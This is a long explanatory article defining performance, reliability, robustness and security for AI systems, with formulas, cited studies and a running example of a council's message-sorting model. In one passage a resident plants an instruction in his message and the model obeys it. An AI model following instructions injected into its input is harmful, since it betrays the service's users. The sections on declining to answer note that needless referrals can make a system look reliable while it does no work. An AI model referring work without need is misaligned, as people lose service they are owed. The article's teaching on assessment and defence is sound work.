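# How performance, reliability, robustness and security are defined for AI systems

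## The four objectives and where the words come from

Performance, reliability, robustness and security are four properties that engineers, regulators and public bodies ask of AI systems. An AI system, in this usage, is the whole deployed arrangement of model, data, software, tools and human checks, as distinct from the model alone. The four words are older than machine learning, and the branches of engineering that supplied them never fully agreed on what they mean. In plain terms:

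- Performance is how well a system does its intended task, measured by a stated metric.
- Reliability is doing what is required without failure, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions.
- Robustness is keeping a stated aspect of performance within a stated tolerance when stated conditions change.
- Security is the protection of stated assets against an adversary with stated goals, knowledge and abilities.

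The word "stated" matters because a system is only ever robust to some change, by some measure, up to some limit. Nobody can test a claim of robustness until somebody writes down all three.

Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. It is closely related to the four objectives but distinct from them. Some bodies, including the UK's Alan Turing Institute, instead use it as the heading for all four.

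### One system, four ways to fail

An imaginary council receives about 400 messages a day through a web form and by email. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, labels each one urgent or routine. Messages labelled urgent go to a duty officer, who answers within the hour, and the rest join a queue that staff clear in five working days. On an ordinary day, 20 of the 400 are really urgent, such as a report of a gas smell in a stairwell or an elderly tenant without heating. The council wants the system to find at least 19 of them.

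Suppose it finds 15 every day because it files every report of mould in a child's bedroom as routine. This is a failure of performance. The system is not good enough at the job, even though the service never goes down, the same message always gets the same label, and nobody has attacked it.

Suppose instead that it averages 19. A tenant reports a broken lift three times in identical words and gets "urgent" twice and "routine" once, and every few weeks the service hangs overnight and labels nothing until morning. The average doesn't show either of these reliability failures. The lift labels also show a lack of consistency, which means giving the same outcome, or taking the same path, when someone runs the same task again. Consistency alone does not make a system reliable, because a system can make the same mistake every time, as the version that missed the mould reports did.

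In a robustness failure, the system does well on the tidy English staff tested it with, but its score falls to 13 out of 20 on messages that are full of phone typos or machine-translated from Polish. A tester who swaps letters to check for this is applying a perturbation, which is a specified change to an input, an instruction, a tool or the surroundings. Inputs can also change without a tester's involvement. In a week of floods, half the messages are about water, and the data the system receives in use no longer resemble the data it was trained and tested on. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

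Suppose a resident who has waited four months for a pothole repair adds a line to his message telling the software to mark it urgent whatever else it contains, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Typos and injected text arrive through the same web form and both produce wrong labels, but only attackers adapt when the council fixes something.

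Safety is relevant to all four objectives. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from reliability. A system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often but always into a harmless state. A sorter that marks every doubtful message urgent would be unreliable but safe, at least while the duty officer can keep up with the messages marked urgent.

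### Definitions from before machine learning

In September 1990, the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, approved a glossary of software terms (IEEE, 1990). The glossary defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". It defines reliability as the ability to "perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period of time".

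The FDA, the American medical regulator, includes both definitions almost unchanged in its *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology*. SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, lists the robustness definition from the 2010 international standard that replaced the IEEE glossary in its entry *Robustness (glossary)* (2025). It also lists two other definitions, about withstanding external demands and adverse conditions, neither of which mentions inputs. The FDA glossary's entry on performance requirements gives speed, accuracy and memory usage as examples. Machine-learning researchers usually use "performance" to mean only accuracy or something like it, but a reader from another branch of engineering can easily think they mean speed.

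Other authors wrote their own versions. Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, compares three: the Shorter Oxford English Dictionary, Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*, and Bertrand Meyer's textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. Wilson (2009), in *Quality Matters*, had already set the same three side by side for working programmers. With the IEEE wording added, they look like this:

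| | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Sturdy; not easily damaged or weakened | Fit to be relied on; trustworthy, safe, sure |
| McConnell | Continuing to function despite invalid inputs or stressful surroundings | Performing the requested functions whenever required, with long gaps between failures |
| Meyer's textbook | Reacting appropriately to abnormal conditions | A concern that takes in both correctness and robustness |
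| IEEE | Functioning correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful surroundings | Performing the required functions under stated conditions for a set time |

The IEEE's definition of robustness requires a system to function correctly, while McConnell's requires only that it continue to function. If the council's sorter receives a garbled urgent message and files it as routine without crashing, it is robust by McConnell's definition but not by the IEEE's. Meyer's "appropriately" allows for a better response, which is to pass the message to a person.

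Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, also includes robustness in reliability. He counted software as reliable when it is both correct and robust or, more plainly, when it has an "absence of bugs". The IEEE glossary kept reliability and robustness separate, so a supplier's announcement that reliability has improved is a reason to expect better handling of strange inputs only under Meyer's definition.

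These definitions all depend on the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do. Wilson reports that Meyer held correctness to be relative and meaningless without a specification to compare against. *Dependable Software* also defines the other words in relation to the specification. Robustness prevents damage when people use a system erroneously outside its specification, and security prevents damage when they use it with hostile intent. This scheme works only as well as the specification does. In *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness*, Shahrokni and Feldt (2012) reviewed 144 papers and found that most dealt with testing or design, while very few explained how to elicit or write a robustness requirement. Two decades after the IEEE definition, researchers had many ways to test for robustness but little advice on deciding how much of it a system needs or what the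 system should be robust against.

### Faults, errors and failures

The fullest of the older vocabularies comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Their umbrella term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They add a second definition as a practical test: a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Under the umbrella come five attributes:

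- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modification and repair

In this scheme, security combines confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, with availability and integrity, both now tied to what users are authorised to do. Robustness is a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to external faults. Performance belongs to the functional specification, which describes what the system is for, and is not listed as an attribute.

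Avižienis and colleagues then describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. In the council's case, the fault is a training set with no examples of mould, and it lies dormant until somebody writes about mould. The error is the label "routine" in the database. The failure occurs when an hour passes and nobody has rung the tenant. If a member of staff happens to sample the routine queue and corrects the label in time, the error does not lead to a failure, and engineers would say the system tolerated the fault.

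Attacks fit the same chain. An attack is a malicious external fault, and a vulnerability is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. The sorter's vulnerability is that it does not separate the council's instructions from the resident's text, and the pothole line is the attack.

Sources define these labels differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* follows a 2017 international standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is how that error appears in the software. Error therefore comes before fault, the reverse of the 2004 order. Two teams that pool their incident records should agree on definitions before counting.

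"Safety" has a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that dependability engineers treat safety as one property among several, whereas people in AI tend to use the word for the overall property they require. They also add resilience, the ability to recover or adapt after a failure or an attack, which would cover the council's plan to go back to reading messages by hand.

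### What learned systems change

Nobody can write a complete specification for "urgent". The council can set a target and supply examples, but no rule settles every message in advance, so the complete specification that Meyer's definition of correctness depends on doesn't exist. Wilson sorted software into correct, defective and unknown, where unknown means that no one has yet checked it against a specification. A learned classifier never quite leaves the unknown category. The 2004 taxonomy suits such a system better, because Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for rather than the written description of it. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". For example, two duty officers who disagree about whether a broken lift is urgent will also disagree about whether the system failed.

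Behaviour also has to be described in terms of rates. One definition of software reliability in the FDA glossary is already a probability that depends on the inputs and on how people use the system. But in ordinary software, a wrong output usually points to a defect that a programmer can find and remove. One mislabelled message out of 20 points to no particular line of code, and the council has already accepted that some messages will be mislabelled, so it needs to know how often this will happen. Accuracy on a test set answers only part of that question because, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, it describes a fixed collection of data that may not resemble the data the system later receives.

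Language models add a further difficulty, because many of them pick their words partly at random, so identical inputs can give different outputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes its principle that a system should behave repeatably under normal conditions from safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, where safety systems must activate reproducibly within tight time limits. Scaramuzza describes developers at a European technology lab who built a chatbot, got inconsistent results from the language model, and responded with repeated tests and extensive benchmarks that required a good deal of money and expertise. They still had to ask when performance was "good enough", which more testing cannot answer unless someone first chooses an acceptable rate.

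Conventional methods also need adjusting when a model acts over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds its context, calls its tools and tracks its state. Conventional systems make retries safe by recognising a repeated request as a duplicate, but an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so the two versions may not match. An item stored by an agent can also be wrong and still pass a conventional integrity check, which only confirms that the item is intact.

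One of their cases shows how a fault leads to a failure. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was logged into "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply for its remaining 81 turns. The fault was the decision to rename the account, the error was the record that Turner had received the question, and the failure was the unfinished task. Across 95 similar failed runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the end, but usually no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so the percentages should be treated with some caution, but the researchers' check against human labels also suggests that faults enter early. In 37 of 88 runs, the origin the researchers identified came before the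 step that people had marked as decisive.

### Saying where a claim holds, and why anyone should believe it

If a system has no complete specification, a claim about it needs another kind of boundary. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim is meant to hold. The council's envelope might cover written messages in English, sent by form or email, in ordinary weeks with a duty officer at work. The system might still work in a flood week, but the claim would not cover it.

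Security needs a second boundary, the threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The man reporting the pothole wants a faster repair, knows that software sorts the messages, and can type anything into the form, but he can't see the council's instructions to the model or alter its training data. A contractor with a staff login can do much more, so a defence that stops the resident may not stop the contractor. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that reliability doesn't need a threat model, because engineers can study it in a benign setting where failures come from design flaws and bugs.

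Assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system has the properties claimed for it. Bloomfield and Rushby require good reasons to believe that harmful behaviour will not occur or will be very rare, for instance no more than once in a million demands. This is hard to show by testing alone. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the council would need about three million messages in a row without a harmful failure. At 400 messages a day, that would take more than twenty years, and the system and the town would have to stay the same throughout. Engineers of conventional critical systems supplement testing with an understanding of how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible at present for learned components, and prefer to surround them with simpler parts that engineers can check. One such part could be a rule that sends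 every message containing the word "gas" to the duty officer, whatever label the model gives it.

Developers set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence to a claim about the system. Reviewers look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, the council might claim that its system finds 19 out of 20 urgent messages and cite a test on last year's correspondence. A reviewer might raise as a defeater that last year had no floods, so the test did not include messages sent during one. In the European Union, developers may also rely on a harmonised standard, a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, because following it gives a presumption of compliance with the law.

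## Formal definitions of performance and reliability

The council's target of 19 urgent messages out of 20 is a rough statement of performance. A formal statement has the same ingredients: a distribution of inputs, a rule for scoring each output, and an average. The performance of a system f over a distribution D is

performance(f, D) = E[s(f(x), y)]

Here x is a message drawn from the distribution D, y is its correct label, and s is the score for one output. E is the expected value, or the average over D. Some engineers replace the score with a loss, which measures how bad an output is, and try to keep its average low.

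Nobody can calculate this average exactly, because D includes messages that no one has written yet. Evaluators estimate it by averaging over a test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark score can estimate expected error, with known error bounds, if certain conditions hold. The textbook condition is that the test items are independent draws from D.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the American standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not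 in generalised accuracy.

Because performance is defined over a distribution of tasks, a system has a separate level of performance for each distribution. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example in which average accuracy falls from 62% to 40% when the mix of tasks changes, although accuracy at each difficulty level stays the same. The paper uses "ability" only for what stays constant.

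Benchmarks often give every subject equal weight, although people use AI systems more for some subjects than others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes the effect for a system that is strong in some regions of a task space and weak in others. In the baseline case, a benchmark that samples each region once, regardless of size, gives an estimate of average reliability that is too optimistic by a factor of two, because users' tasks fall more often in the large regions. One proposed correction is to weight each subject's score by its share of actual use.

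### Accuracy, precision and recall

The score is a choice too, and a different choice can reverse a ranking. Here two versions of the sorter label the same 400 messages, 20 of them urgent:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, labelled urgent | 19 | 14 |
| Urgent, labelled routine | 1 | 6 |
| Routine, labelled urgent | 38 | 6 |
| Routine, labelled routine | 342 | 374 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% |
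| Precision | 33% | 70% |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Precision is the share of messages labelled urgent that are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent messages that the sorter finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Version B scores higher on accuracy, precision and F1 (0.70 to 0.49), but only version A meets the council's target. Accuracy is a poor guide because 380 of the 400 messages are routine. A program that labelled everything routine would be 95% accurate, well above version A, but would miss every urgent message, including any report of a gas leak.

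The council can use expected loss to choose between the versions if it can decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, for the duty officer's wasted time, and a missed urgent message counts as a loss of c. Version A's loss for the day is 38 + c and version B's is 6 + 6c, so version A is better whenever c is more than 6.4. It surely is, because missing a gas leak is worse than having the officer look at seven pothole reports unnecessarily.

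These figures also depend on the share of messages that are urgent. If floods bring 100 urgent messages a day instead of 20, and each version keeps the same error rates on urgent and routine messages, version A's precision rises from 33% to 76%. Both versions are then about 91% accurate, so version B loses its lead.

The same measures apply to agents that call software tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists formulas in which recall is the share of required tools that the agent calls correctly, precision is the share of its calls that are correct, and accuracy counts only fully correct responses. An agent that needs two tools, calls both correctly and then calls a third unnecessarily has 100% recall, 67% precision and zero accuracy on that task.

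One day's messages are also a small sample. Version A's recall of 95% rests on 20 messages and has a standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, of about five percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger if eight of those messages report the same burst pipe, because the sorter will probably get all eight right or all eight wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting standard errors beside scores and correcting them for clusters of related questions. On real evaluations, the corrected errors could be more than three times the uncorrected ones. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold difference means that the test held only as much information as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

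An average score can also hide how a system fails. NIST describes two tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the table task, results varied mostly between questions and were fairly consistent on any one question. On the logic task, the models more often gave inconsistent results on the same question. A user could learn which tables not to give a model, but this approach is less useful when the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong.

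### Reliability over time and per demand

Reliability concerns an unbroken run of correct service. The standard American definition, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adopt as their starting point, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. If T is the time until the system first fails, then

R(t) = P(T > t)

The failure rate at time t is the probability of failing in the next short interval, given survival so far, divided by the length of the interval. When the rate is a constant λ, reliability is R(t) = e^(−λt) and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. If the council's service hangs once every 21 days on average, the probability of a full week without a hang is e^(−7/21), or 72%. The probability of getting through 21 days, the mean time to failure, is only 37%.

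Clock time suits a service that runs continuously. For systems that act only when somebody calls on them, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, engineers use the probability of failure per demand, p. If demands are independent and alike, the probability of n successes in a row is

R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The value of p depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) illustrates this with a railway system that detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. This means the system misses at most one person in a million in the environment where the trains are expected to run. The figure could not be used to predict the system's sensitivity on a different line with more fog.

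For a classifier, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) defines the profile as a probability density over every possible input. Nobody can write down this density for photographs or letters, so assessors usually divide the inputs into groups and estimate how often each occurs. If no test has failed, *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates p by adding up pᵢ / (2 + tᵢ) over the groups, where pᵢ is a group's share of use and tᵢ is the number of tests run on it.

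Suppose 80% of the council's messages are in ordinary English and 20% are machine translations, and the sorter has passed 998 tests on ordinary English and 98 on translations. The estimate is 0.8/1,000 + 0.2/100, or 2.8 failures per 1,000 demands, and most of it comes from the translations. Moving 270 tests from ordinary English to translations would have lowered the estimate to about 1.6 per 1,000.

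### Long tasks and failure-free tests

An agent that arranges a repair in 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of finishing without an error. With 100 steps, the chance falls to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the agent to have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, its chance of failure at each step could be no more than about 1 in 10,000. These calculations apply when every step has to succeed, nobody corrects mistakes along the way, and failures are independent.

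The same formula can be solved for the number of trials a test needs. Suppose an assessor wants to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. If p were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The smallest n that brings this down to 0.05 or less is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, a test needs 3/p trials without a failure, where p is the bound being tested. If one trial fails, the total needed in this example rises to roughly 4,700. Good systems can also fail the test, since one that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

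The council receives 3,000 messages in eight days, which is enough for the test. But if the failure that matters is a missed urgent message, only urgent messages count as demands. The council receives 20 of those a day, so the test takes 150 days.

The calculation for the 20-step task no longer holds if failures are correlated. If one cause, such as a bad login, makes every step fail on 1% of tasks and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 99% of the time and so does the whole task. If each step has the same success rate but no two steps fail on the same task, the whole task succeeds only 80% of the time. A per-step success rate of 99% therefore implies only that the whole-task rate is between 80% and 99% for 20 steps, and between zero and 99% for 100 steps.

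Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor has some doubt about whether tests are independent, a growing number of tests without a failure can eventually reduce the assessor's justified confidence in the system. Even a good system, with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per test, has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests. A mediocre system could easily pass all 300,000 if the tests were unrepresentatively easy or the checker overlooked its failures. After enough successes, these explanations fit the results better than a good system tested independently, so a few isolated failures can justify more confidence than none.

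Software simple enough to be free of faults is an exception. If an assessor starts out 70% confident that the software is perfect, and assigns a 10% probability to successes coming in correlated runs, then under Salako and Zhao's formula the assessor's confidence in perfection rises towards a ceiling of about 87%. This exception is of little help for learned systems. Salako and Zhao do not expect the machine-learning software in self-driving cars to be fault-free.

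Test results can be correlated simply because the same input was tested more than once. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, built a system that reads official hazard statements for chemicals from a regulator's web pages. They submitted nine substances ten times each to three language models and had 267 results after excluding three server errors. They put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267, because ten readings of the acetone page are not ten different demands. The best model made no mistakes in 90 runs. With 95% confidence, this supports a failure probability below about 3% if the runs were independent, but only below about 28% if they amount to nine independent trials.

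Tunctürk and colleagues also asked whether a majority vote among the three models would be more reliable than one model alone. Their formula adds the probability that the voting software fails to the probability that at least two models fail together, so adding models cannot push the system's failure rate below the voting software's. They estimated that the vote had a 53% to 70% chance of handling ten demands without failure, compared with 69% to 99.5% for the best model alone, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. The actual results were better than this cautious estimate, as only one of 90 votes failed, after a server error had left two models to agree between themselves.

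A change in the operating envelope causes a simpler problem, because p describes only the old envelope. If a website redesign lowers an agent's success rate at each step from 99% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps falls from 82% to 54%, and of completing 100 steps from 37% to under 5%. Similarly, 3,000 trials without a failure in dry weeks are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a flood.

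### Reliability claims for agents

According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the classical definition of reliability presupposes a clear notion of failure, an operational profile, and a bounded set of operating conditions. It finds all three ill-defined for agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. It therefore measures behaviour with twelve metrics while the formal theory is still being developed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep the classical framework and require anyone who claims reliability to supply the missing definitions.

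They call the result the reliability triangle. A reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an operational envelope and documented evidence. The failure definition has to cover unacceptable conduct, such as a privacy breach, as well as wrong results. The envelope has to include the drift and attacks that the developers expect. Including attacks is surprising, since Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat reliability as something engineers can study without an attacker. For the council, such a claim might be that the sorter misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages, for English messages in ordinary weeks, based on 300 consecutive urgent messages without a miss.

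R(t) describes only the first failure, but a message sorter keeps working after each mistake. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), Pan and colleagues therefore model repeated failures as a counting process N(t), the number of failures up to time t. They list the usual models for this process. A homogeneous Poisson process has a constant failure rate, while a non-homogeneous one lets the rate rise or fall. In a renewal process, the system starts afresh after every failure. Pan and colleagues object that earlier work with these models left out errors in one module that trigger errors in another.

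In this scheme an update counts as a repair, whether it retrains the model, revises a policy or narrows the system's permissions. Engineers compare N(t) before and after to see if the repair worked. They also need a record of exposure, meaning the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Suppose a system receives 20 urgent messages a day and misses twelve in the month before an update and five in the two weeks after. The miss rate falls only from 2.0% to about 1.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the count fell by more than half.

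Calling an update a repair is useful because it requires engineers to record the change and check its effect. But the term can be too favourable, since a repair suggests a return to working order and a new model version can break things that used to work. Pan and colleagues recognise this and want affected parts retested after any change to a prompt, model or tool, because earlier evidence may no longer apply. This rule is hard to follow when updates are frequent. A council whose supplier replaces the model every month sees about 600 urgent messages per version, enough to support a failure probability of 1 in 200 at best, and can never finish the 150-day test before the model changes.

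### Right answers for bad reasons

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Pan and colleagues make this reasoning part of the required function, so they count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. They call a system reliable only if its reasoning steps are sound, rest on checked sources, leave out nothing important and are consistent across repeated runs of the task.

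If the sorter marks a gas leak as urgent because the resident typed in capitals, it will miss the next leak reported in lower case. Counting the first result as a failure, even though it was correct, gives the council a warning before anyone is harmed. A system's reasoning matters even more when it authorises an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment.

Others have grounds to reject the rule. Tunctürk and colleagues count only outcomes, so an answer is correct when its set of hazard codes matches the regulator's record. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, bad reasoning behind a correct label is an error that has not yet become a failure. Pan and colleagues themselves raise the problem that a model's written reasoning can be a rationalization produced after the fact, and that passing a check that the reasoning determined the answer does not prove that it did. An assessor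 who marks the written steps may therefore not be marking the reasoning that produced the answer.

The rule also requires more accurate marking. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound reasoning, they will record about 60 failures in 3,000 trials of a flawless system, too many to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A workable compromise is to count bad reasoning as a failure where the reasons are part of the service, as in a letter explaining why the council refused a repair, or where they trigger an action. When the system outputs only a label, it seems better to record reasoning errors separately, as early warnings.

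### Declining to answer

Pan and colleagues count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and stops or passes the case to a person. This partly fits older practice. Salako and Zhao observe that taking no action can be the required action, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a system that often fails into a harmless state as safe but unreliable. A resident waiting for an answer may well also consider such a system unreliable.

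The way referrals are counted can greatly change the result. Suppose the sorter passes 100 of its 400 messages to staff and gets three of the other 300 wrong. Its failure rate is 0.75% if referrals count as successes and nearly 26% if they count as failures. Among the messages it actually labelled, the rate is 1%. If referrals count as successes, a sorter that referred every message would be perfectly reliable even though it labelled nothing.

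Pan and colleagues' condition is meant to exclude this, because it requires each referral to respond to a real gap in the system's reasoning. Somebody must judge whether each referral was necessary, and the council needs to see how many referrals there were. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking unnecessary overrides and the time people spend on review. Reporting wrong answers, justified referrals and needless referrals separately would let the council apply its own definition.

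### The reliability of a measurement

Statisticians use "reliability" in a different sense, to mean how consistent a measurement is when repeated. Classical test theory defines it as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, which include noise. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. If the same test is used on models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2, reliability drops to 0.5. Reliability therefore depends on the group of systems tested as well as on the test, and it can be high even if every system in the group performs badly.

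In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) scored 19 models on how well they work in a team. They ran each test three times and kept a third of the tasks private as a check. The lowest-ranked model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 19.9% on the public tasks and 18.7% on the private ones. The private score has a margin of seven points either way, but the two scores are close enough to call the measurement fairly repeatable, even though the model is a very unreliable teammate.

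## Formal definitions of robustness

A reliability claim covers stated conditions, and a robustness claim covers changes to those conditions. Machine-learning researchers apply the word to changes as different as altered pixels, new hospitals and rephrased questions. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, looked for a structure that these uses share and found four parts:

- The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a system's accuracy.
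- The modifier is whatever changes, such as the messages the system receives.
- The domain is the range of changes that the claim covers.
- The tolerance is the largest movement of the target that the user will accept.

A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols,

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain

T is the target, M is the modifier, m is one value of the modifier, d measures how far the target moves, and α is the tolerance. The notation do(M) = m means setting the modifier to m and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose residents who type on their phones at night make more typos and also report more emergencies. If the council compares messages that contain typos with messages that don't, it mixes the effect of the spelling with the effect of the topic. The council can separate the two effects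 by adding typos to the same messages.

A complete robustness claim for the council's sorter might be that recall falls by no more than two percentage points when a tester swaps up to three pairs of neighbouring letters in each message. Recall is the target, spelling is the modifier, zero to three swaps per message is the domain, and a drop of up to two points is the tolerance.

Because of the word "every", a single bad value of m is enough to break robustness, however rare it is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from estimates of uncertainty, which weight each scenario by its probability. A week in which nearly all messages are machine translations may be too unlikely to affect the expected recall, but if the domain includes such a week, the sorter must still perform well in it to be robust. The domain can't include everything, because every model does badly on some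 distribution of data. No system can therefore meet an ISO definition that requires it to keep up its performance "under any circumstances".

The target can be performance, a single prediction or an explanation, and stability in the target is not always desirable. For example, saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but researchers found that the maps barely depended on the specifics of the model. Freiesleben and Grote count this robustness against the maps, because an explanation of a model should change when the model does.

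In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper about EU law, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reduce the four parts to two questions for testers: robustness of what, and robustness to what? Testers answer the first by choosing a measure of performance, based on which mistakes do the most harm. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues would protect precision, since hiding a few harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. For a system that detects shoplifters, a shop may prefer to protect recall.

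A system can be robust on one measure but not on another. Version A of the council's sorter found 19 of 20 urgent messages and raised 38 false alarms. Suppose that on messages full of typos it still finds 19 of 20 but raises 95 false alarms. Its recall stays at 95%, but its precision falls from 33% to 17%.

### Changed data

The simplest mathematical form takes the formula for performance and replaces the original distribution D with a shifted one, D′:

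performance(f, D′) = E′[s(f(x), y)]

E′ is the average over D′, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The system is robust to this shift if its performance on D′ differs from its performance on D by no more than the tolerance.

Shifts can come from the surroundings, from an attacker or from the system itself. As an example of the first, Freiesleben and Grote cite a field study in Thailand of a model that had matched certified specialists at grading eye photographs. In the clinics, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. The system itself would cause a shift if, for example, residents learned that messages mentioning children get faster answers and began to mention children more often.

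The link between inputs and correct labels can also change while the inputs look the same. Loss of smell was a strong sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but a weaker one by the end of 2022, so a model trained on 2020 data would have made errors on later patients who described their symptoms in the same words.

A test on one shifted distribution says little about any other, so assessors who want to cover more can take the worst case over a whole set of distributions:

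worst-case loss(f) = max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here ℓ is the loss, 𝒫 is a set of distributions, Q is a distribution in 𝒫, and E_Q is the average over Q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, calls 𝒫 the ambiguity set and describes it as a family of distributions consistent with prior knowledge.

Suppose the sorter misses 5% of urgent messages written in tidy English and 35% of those that residents have machine-translated. If translations make up 20% of urgent messages, it misses 11% overall. If the council knows only that their share is between 10% and 50%, the worst case is 20%. If it assumes nothing about the share, the worst case is 35%, because every urgent message could be a translation. Allowing a wider range of possible shares gives a guarantee that holds in more situations, but with a higher worst-case miss rate. The council has to choose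 the range itself, because the mathematics does not determine it.

An assessor who can't list the groups in advance can put into 𝒫 every distribution within some distance of the observed data. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to go. Although the set contains infinitely many distributions, *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that for many loss functions, finding the worst one reduces to a finite problem that standard methods can solve. According to a later survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a worst distribution around N observed inputs needs at most N + 1 points when the loss is continuous and bounded.

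### The worst version of each input

Another form looks for the worst version of each message before it takes the average:

adversarial loss(f) = E[max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

U(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the claim covers, and x′ is one of them. For images, U(x) is usually every image within a distance r of x. One common measure is the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

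A message of 200 characters has 199 pairs of adjacent characters that a tester could swap. If the sorter labels 198 of the altered messages correctly, it scores 99.5% on random swaps. By the adversarial formula, it fails on this message because one swap produces a wrong label. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, call the first property corruption robustness and the second adversarial robustness. A careless typist would make the bad swap about once in 200 typos, whereas an attacker would search for it. An attacker might also want more than a wrong label, which is a matter for security.

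Testers are often unsure which changes belong in U(x). *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses "tolerance" for a way of allowing for this uncertainty. Freiesleben and Grote use the same word for a limit on how far the target may move, so the tolerances reported in two papers may be different quantities.

### What counts as an error

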